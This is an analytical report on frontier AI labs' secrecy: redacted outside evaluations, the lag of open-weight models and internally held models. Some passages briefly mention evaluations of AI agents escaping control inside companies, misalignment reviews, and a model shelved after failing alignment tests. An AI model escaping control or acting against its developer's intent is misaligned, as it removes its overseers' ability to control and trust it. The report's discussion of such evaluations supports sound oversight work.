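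Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought a good deal of control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Another person said that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

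Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, and that it kept a right to approve reports only from firms new to its systems. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

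Anthropic's account doesn't quite match the terms of at least one review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their work for METR, an evaluator it had already used several times. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

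Money can also limit what evaluators feel able to say. Anthropic pays Accenture, the first firm it chose to work inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such arrangements.

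Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may disclose the redactions and say whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

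METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose first results came out on November 5, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

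Redactions were much lighter in several evaluations that dealt mainly with risk:

| Evaluation | Subject | What the companies removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | Risks from one OpenAI model | Some details and longer extracts of the model's reasoning, with no effect on the conclusions |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | AI agents escaping control inside companies | Nothing else important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
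| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Misalignment in Anthropic's models | Nothing |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Most of the most informative evidence |

The details of the GPT-5 redactions come from METR's Sato. The pilot is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pattern fits the companies' incentives, since a rival could use evidence about faster research but would gain little from learning that a model misbehaves. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because Jurkovic and colleagues had read only Anthropic's internal risk report and so had less confidential information to reveal than the team that worked inside the company.

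Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how an omission can change what readers conclude. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two, though the wording was defensible because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

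METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that conclusions like these are not enough, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI and cannot develop one if they have to rely on other people's private judgment. Anthropic defends redaction on the grounds that the same evidence could speed up its competitors, which might also add to the risk. In the November assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it. Outsiders can read METR's verdict, but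 without the redacted evidence they cannot check whether they would have reached the same one.

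## How quickly outsiders catch up using public papers

A company that keeps a method secret benefits from it only until a rival has something as good. Outsiders can measure how long the rival takes to catch up, even though they can't examine the secret method. That time depends partly on what the rival can learn from public papers.

A paper can save another team work by describing a method the team can copy. If it also lists the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training, the team can skip the many trial runs needed to find them. A list of failed attempts helps the team avoid dead ends, and working code saves it weeks of debugging.

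Rivals can learn that a result is possible even from an announcement that explains nothing about how it was achieved. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months using limited public information.

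### The transformer, 2017–18

When Google researchers posted *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017, they gave other teams nearly everything they needed to build a transformer. The central operation fits on one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The model gives each piece of text a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares a piece's query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Each piece can therefore draw directly on any other part of the passage. Dividing the results of the comparisons by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>*, the length of a key, keeps them from growing so large that the model learns very slowly. A team working without the paper could have taken weeks to find this correction.

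"Attention Is All You Need" gave the number of layers, the learning-rate schedule and the hardware. The larger model trained in three and a half days on eight chips. The paper also listed variants that had done worse, including one with a single attention head per layer instead of several in parallel, which scored 0.9 points lower on a standard translation measure. Google also released code.

OpenAI published its first GPT model a year after Google published the transformer. The paper described the architecture in a few lines, because the model largely followed Google's design. OpenAI used only the half of the transformer that generates text, as another Google team had already done in a January 2018 paper. OpenAI's own contribution was mainly in the training. It first trained the model to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then adapted it to particular tasks. Google built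 on that idea in its BERT model, published in October 2018, and made one version the same size as GPT so that readers could compare the two.

### Copies of GPT-3, 2020–22

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of May 2020 included the architecture and the main hyperparameters for eight model sizes. OpenAI did not release the training code, the full dataset or the trained parameters.

EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, set out to build an open copy of GPT-3. Searching for good hyperparameters at full scale was impractical, so it chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had published for its 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022 with about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. Meta released a full-size copy, OPT-175B, that May, along with a logbook of the crashes and restarts during its training.

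Rough estimates exist of how much each kind of information mattered. They are informed guesses with wide ranges.

| Information about GPT-3 | Did OpenAI publish it? | Estimated effect on the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Yes | Saved EleutherAI about two weeks; could save 1% to 20% of the computing cost of a copy |
| Training code | No | Would have saved EleutherAI about two months and Meta about two weeks |
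| Dataset, and code to prepare it | No | Cost EleutherAI about four weeks |

On these figures, EleutherAI might have finished about three months sooner if OpenAI had published everything. The wait for an open copy lasted nearly two years, so most of it must have had other causes, such as a shortage of chips, money and experienced engineers. Meta had more of all three, so OpenAI's code would have helped it less.

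DeepMind finished training Gopher, a larger and generally stronger model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. It announced Gopher a year later, so anyone comparing the dates of the two papers would have thought DeepMind took 18 months.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1, 2024–25

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and showed that the model's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

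Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it used. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, it released the parameters of DeepSeek-R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model.

The algorithm in that paper was older than o1. DeepSeek had published it in February 2024 under the name GRPO, for group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same question many times, and a program gives each answer *i* a reward *r<sub>i</sub>* by a fixed rule, such as whether the final number is right or the code runs. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

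$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose four of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the correct answers. Nobody has to write examples of good reasoning, and DeepSeek did not need to train a second large model to judge the answers, which an older method required.

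*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. For the experimental one, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied this training directly to its existing V3 base model. The share of problems the model solved on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

DeepSeek built R1 itself in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
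2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks.
3. It had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones, and trained on these and other material. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, puts this set at about 800,000 examples.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time to a wider range of requests, to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

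R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 79.2% for the finished version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. It did a little worse on a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 71.5% to o1's 75.7%.

DeepSeek also reported two approaches that failed. One rewarded each step of the reasoning separately, and the other searched through possible solutions as game-playing programs do. Many researchers had guessed that o1 relied on something like these, so the reported failures were useful to them. DeepSeek withheld its training data and code, and within days Hugging Face started a public project to reconstruct them.

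OpenAI published much of the recipe for GPT-3, yet an open copy of the same size took nearly two years. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in about four months, although OpenAI had withheld the recipe. Secrecy alone can't explain these times, and cost explains much of the difference. Copying GPT-3 required a training run that few organizations could afford, whereas DeepSeek already had a strong base model and later put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000. There were also far more well-funded competitors in 2024 than in 2020.

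### Timing the lag

The simplest way to measure catch-up time is to count the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the release of an open-weight model that matched it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over several years. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the parameters on November 4.

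By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. Its lag behind Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it had matched, had grown by 29 days to 93, although no one had released a new model. Estimates that average the lag over calendar days include this waiting time, so they will usually exceed the lag on release day.

Epoch AI's estimate of four months for 2026 is such an average. As in its comparison of Chinese and American models, Epoch AI worked day by day from January 1 to May 28, but here it used a statistical test to decide when an open-weight model had caught up. It repeatedly drew random samples from the real benchmark results and recalculated every model's ECI score each time. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials.

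This rule is generous. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November, but the rule could count them as level because the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap substantially. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The earlier figure of three months, for January 2023 to October 2025, came from a different calculation. Epoch AI measured the time between closed and open-weight models reaching the same level of capability, then averaged across levels to get 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. It left out levels that only closed models had reached, however long ago they had reached them. The later estimate of four months is well inside the interval, so the two figures are poor evidence that open-weight models have fallen further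 behind.

The same model can have two different lags, depending on the starting date. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so its lag is zero if counted from the last day the frontier was no better. Raschka's figure of 71 days is counted from the first day a closed model reached Llama's score, when GPT-4o came out. Both figures are reasonable because closed models made little progress in between.

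### Public tests, private tests and hacking

Developers can tune their models to the questions in a public benchmark or train on them by accident. A 2026 comparison covered nine public benchmarks and eight whose questions are wholly or partly private. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, mostly five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model passed each one. The lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

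The obvious explanation for the difference is that developers of open-weight models tune more heavily to public tests, but some of it may come from how the tests are run. To keep their questions secret, some testers use outside companies to run Chinese open-weight models, and faulty setups at those companies can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to much of one private mathematics benchmark, which could have helped its models reach a given score sooner. The comparison uses about 110 data points, and Claude made many of the decisions about which to include, subject to human review.

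On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

Researchers also measure how far outsiders lag in hacking ability, because governments want to know how long defenders have before a dangerous skill becomes available to everyone. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) place that score between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

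The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter lag in July, using two kinds of test described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second result less because it has few such simulations. It had measured lags of six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed.

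CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability about four months behind the frontier. It rated the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. So the model was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, while Epoch AI's two indexes suggest the reverse for open-weight models as a group.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
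|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, judging furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
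| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026 | 3 months |

Raschka's figure is the newest and among the lowest, partly because of one very good model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the Progress Index. Three to six months is a fair summary of the lag in general ability on familiar kinds of test. The private benchmarks are probably a better guide to the lag on work that developers can't prepare their models for.

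### Whether short lags mean few secrets

If the leading companies had many valuable secrets, one might expect everyone else to be years behind. Developers trying to catch up also have much less computing power, which must cause some of their lag, so less of it can be due to secrets. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. It also estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

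Large companies that keep secrets from one another also reach similar levels of capability. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported ECI scores of 169 for Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models and 166 for Google's. Each company may know things the others don't, but at that time no company's private knowledge had given it a large lead over the other two in released models.

Followers can catch up in ways other than reading papers and repeating the discoveries, so their speed alone doesn't show how much the papers revealed. The most important of these is probably distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek's R1 paper compares distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly, and 72.6% when DeepSeek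 instead trained it on R1's answers. A follower can therefore do better by copying a strong model's output than by using the method that made it strong.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1 and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios.

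Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defenses against copying. Moonshot attributes the jump in Kimi K3's performance to its own changes to the architecture and training. The improvement is some evidence that Moonshot has capable researchers, but it could also have collected American models' answers before the defenses were strengthened or found a way around them. Epoch AI thinks distillation might reduce the computing power a developer needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten, and that a model still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings.

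Researchers also take secrets with them when they change employers. Several of the researchers behind GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and no publication policy could have stopped them from taking what they knew. Secrets can also be stolen. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and software while secretly working with Chinese companies. A method that a rival gets through hiring or theft was clearly worth having, but the faster it leaks, the shorter the lag and the less valuable the method appears.

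The same lag can result from very different amounts of private knowledge. Suppose weaker hardware puts a follower three months behind, the leader's secrets add one month, and the follower copies nothing. The lag is four months. It is also four months if the secrets instead add five months and the follower makes up four by copying the leader's model through distillation. An outsider who has only the dates can't tell these cases apart.

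Epoch AI notes that a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release might still need about three months to train a model with it, so training time could account for most of a four-month lag. But MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have a lot to work out for themselves.

A company can also have many secrets even when the lag is short, because new discoveries replace those that rivals have matched. If it makes ten useful discoveries a month and rivals take four months to match each one, it always has about 40 that nobody else has. If it makes 100 a month and the lag is still four months, it has about 400.

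The lag of open-weight models doesn't measure how much a competent team could do with public papers alone, because few open-weight developers rely only on them. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI have all released open-weight models, and each could use private research to build them. Even the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code, used distillation from other models to make Olmo 3.

The dates show how long a released capability stays exclusive to closed models, at least as far as the tests can measure it, but only for levels that an open-weight model has since reached. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and nobody can yet say how long open-weight models will take to gain those 31 points. AISI similarly cautioned that GLM-5.2's four months did not predict how soon anyone would match the jump in hacking ability that came with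 Claude Mythos Preview in April. Three months after AISI's report, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos on Epoch AI's hacking index.

The leading companies have also had each capability before open-weight developers for at least as long as the lag, because these estimates count from when a developer releases or announces a closed model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model internally for two months before launch, and an open-weight model matched it four months after launch, the company was six months ahead.

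## Models and results that laboratories keep internal

The internal lead is the time between when a laboratory has a capability and when the public can use it. Laboratories rarely announce when a model first worked, so outsiders have to rely on dates that companies mention later or that reporters uncover.

### Dating unreleased models

| Model | Earliest known internal date | First public word of it | Public release | Lead |
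|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, when training ended | March 14, 2023 | March 14, 2023 | About seven months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | July 19, 2025 | Still unreleased in late August 2025 | More than a month |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | March 2026 at the latest | Late March 2026, in the press after a leak | June 9, 2026, in the form of Fable 5, a model of the same class | About two and a half months or more |
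| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | September 1, 2026 | September 8, 2026 | Still unreleased on October 6, 2026 | At least five weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 at the latest | September 28, 2026, in the press | None; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | No end date |
| Anthropic's newest internal model | November 2026 | December 4, 2026 | Still unreleased on December 4, 2026 | Continuing |

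GPT-4 is the only one of these with firm dates for both the start and the end of the period when it was kept internal. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before the release.

OpenAI's olympiad model scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three people had worked toward this for about two months, so the capability was probably only weeks old when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, but later that month Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the public would have to wait months for the olympiad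 model. A company can therefore release a new product while keeping internal a model that is better at some things.

*Fortune* revealed in late March 2026, after a data leak, that Claude Mythos existed, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model. In April the company gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could find flaws in their software before attackers did. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. These probably included requests about hacking, in which case the public waited even longer for the hacking capability.

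OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on September 28, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the model because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Customers got its successor in November and will probably never use GPT-6.1 Astra.

The starting date can change a lead by months. "Finished training" often refers to the end of pretraining, after which developers may spend months on reinforcement learning and other improvements. The GPT-4 of August 2022 was not yet the model customers received, so seven months somewhat overstates how long OpenAI had the finished model. The date staff began using a model would be more informative, because the model could speed up the company's own research from then on, but companies seldom publish that date.

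Announcements are the easiest to date and usually give the shortest lead. For GPT-4 the lead is zero, or even negative, because Microsoft had been running its Bing chatbot on GPT-4 for about five weeks before OpenAI announced the model.

A vague remark can leave a wide range of estimates for how long a laboratory kept a model internal. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier, but he didn't make clear whether he meant the version released in June 2024 or the improved one released that October. The gap between training and release was two to five months if he meant the June version and six to nine months if he meant the October one.

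The table also leaves out every model that outsiders have never heard of. GPT-6.1 Astra might have been one of them if the press had not found out about it. An average over released models omits the longest leads, which belong to models that companies never release. Laboratories also abandon some models because they are no better than existing ones, but leaving those out does not distort an estimate of the frontier.

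Some models could appear twice in this section. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model behind its September result as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra," which could also fit GPT-6.1 Astra. However, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, posted eight days after the news that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved, says the company was still working to release the model behind the result, which suggests that the two were different.

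### Theorems as evidence

New mathematical proofs are also evidence of what unreleased models can do, because a model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had found. If the proof comes with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, outsiders can confirm that it is correct without relying on the company's word.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an employee had asked an unreleased Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow a regular pattern. Mathematicians had already shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros in question lie where the hypothesis puts them. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, but it raised that figure to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same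 techniques to lead to a full proof.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis by other means. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but many of them don't update their forecasts continuously, as Mowshowitz notes.

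Outsiders can date this success unusually well because Anthropic had published Claude's earlier failure. Claude could not prove the hypothesis in the attempt reported on August 10, and Alpöge's timeline puts the completed proof on November 16. A better model may not have been the only reason Claude succeeded. The timeline starts with a result that OpenAI published on October 6, and Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

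An internal model also solved the invariant subspace problem, and Anthropic published the answer on December 2. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, a well-behaved transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions) maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. Claude's five-page paper constructs an operator that doesn't. According to the Spanish mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer checks. Two days later, Kaplan's charts showed that the company did have a model well ahead of its public ones.

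Such results are less useful for measuring how far ahead internal models are, because public models have also solved famous problems. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?*, argues that access to unreleased models gives company researchers a significant advantage over everyone else. But his main example is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture for which Alpöge used Fable 5, a model already on sale.

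Academics have had similar success. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, theorists had sought a deterministic method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the three wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, a public model, had generated all the main ideas.

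OpenAI has described one case in which a public model and an internal one worked on the same question. GPT-5.2 proposed a formula about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, and an internal model then proved it. The internal model may have been better at proofs, or it may have run for longer.

Computing power matters too. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. About 10,000 copies of the model worked on the problem at once for 88 hours, according to The Next Web, and Axios reports that this cost millions of dollars. Few customers could spend that much on one question, so OpenAI would have kept part of its advantage even if it had released the model that day.

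A month later OpenAI published a large batch of results that had taken far less effort, on average about three hours of thinking on ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) lists 372 problems, while IBTimes UK reported 700 papers. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372, or about 234, as fully solved. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of them.

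Readers could not have calculated that rate without the number of attempts. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced ten advances by an internal version of Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) pointed out that the company did not give the number of failures. Even in October, only ten results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

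### Two proofs on the same day

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, answering a question that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. VP contains the families of polynomials that a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications can compute. VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers *a*:

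$$\text{perm}(A)=\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

The permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix adds up every product of *n* entries that takes one from each row and column. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half the terms, and computers can calculate it quickly. Anthropic proved that the permanent needs at least $e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ operations for some positive constant *c*, and OpenAI proved a weaker bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since any fixed power $n^k$ equals $e^{k\log n}$, both bounds eventually exceed every power of *n*, which is enough to separate the two classes.

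*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) puts Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases about four hours apart, while *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (WATTBA, 2026) puts them more than five hours apart. If the companies had each picked a random time within the same 30 days, the chance of releasing within five hours of each other would have been about 1.4%. It is much more likely that Anthropic's release prompted OpenAI's, which would mean OpenAI had its 30-page manuscript ready or nearly ready.

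OpenAI's own records support this. WATTBA reports that the company's list of changes dates the result to November 6, 17 days before publication. Outsiders can't check that date, and OpenAI had a reason to prefer an early one, although it left mathematicians to decide who came first. If OpenAI had posted a hash of the manuscript on November 6, as Hoskinson did with the title of the lattice paper, anyone could have verified the date later.

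A short interval between two releases doesn't always mean that the second company had held its result for long. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result 12 hours after Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced solutions to closely related problems. But OpenAI had begun work only on September 1, after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The work took 88 hours, so OpenAI could have finished by September 5, three days before its announcement. So when two releases come a week apart, the second company may have started work only after the first release.

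Two teams can also reach the same result without either being a laboratory that keeps its work internal. In July, two academic teams posted the same result within hours of each other. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes how they had used a public model in different ways.

The VP ≠ VNP proofs may also share some ideas. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, and OpenAI's manuscript cites an October result from Claude for one of its methods. The match is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many other unpublished results the two companies have in common.

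OpenAI tends to publish results in batches, which suggests that it often has finished ones waiting. If its model produced the October results at a steady rate from September 1, the average one waited about two and a half weeks. The day after VP ≠ VNP, the company published another major theorem, about the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers. That number grows roughly as *n* to some power. In October OpenAI had proved that the power is at most 9/4, and now it proved that the power can't be lower (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). The paper's date doesn't show whether the company had held that proof for weeks or found it that morning.

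Individuals also affect when results are published. Alpöge asked Amodei on a Sunday night about announcing the Riemann proof and published it that Friday, soon after Anthropic's initial public offering. He called the timing "horrible" but felt he could not wait longer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026).

The known delays in publishing theorems are days or a few weeks. Laboratories have more reason to publish theorems quickly than most other results, because mathematicians credit whoever publishes first and a proof reveals little about how a company trained its model. They may keep their training methods private for much longer.

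### Whether the gap is widening

Delaney and Acharya expected the gap between internal and public models to grow. If a model can do AI research, a company that sells access to it also helps its rivals do that research. The company can instead keep the model internal and use it to build a better one, which it then has even more reason to keep. They thought companies might never release some of their most important systems.

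Field and colleagues asked researchers about this possibility in August and September 2025. Of the 20 with a clear view, ten expected such models to stay internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on matters such as the company's culture.

Participants expected secrecy mainly because of competition, which came up in 12 interviews. Ten mentioned a shortage of computing power, since a chip that serves customers can't run experiments at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would have to charge customers a lot for selling access to be worthwhile.

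The main argument on the other side, also raised in ten interviews, was financial. Laboratories need revenue and investors, and one participant, a startup founder, said that "holding a model back is expensive." A company that waits may also lose customers to a faster rival. Participants in seven interviews raised the possibility that a government would stop a company from keeping such a powerful system to itself.

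The interviews are better evidence of the researchers' arguments than of how common each view is. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and the interviewers had found some of them by searching for papers on AI that improves itself. Claude sorted their answers into categories.

Release dates so far don't show that companies are holding models back for longer. GPT-4 was released seven months after its training ended, while the public got a model in the same class as Mythos Preview about two and a half months after first hearing of Mythos Preview. Because the two periods are measured from different starting points, the comparison doesn't prove that leads have shortened either. Anthropic has also kept releasing new models while, by its own estimate, AI was making its research almost twice as fast. That counts against the strongest version of Delaney and Acharya's argument, in which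 a company stops selling its best models once they speed up its research.

A company can sell a good model while keeping a better one private. One participant in the interviews expected laboratories to train a large model, keep it internal and use it to train the cheaper models that customers get. Laboratories could then release models often while their best internal models remained much more capable than the public ones.

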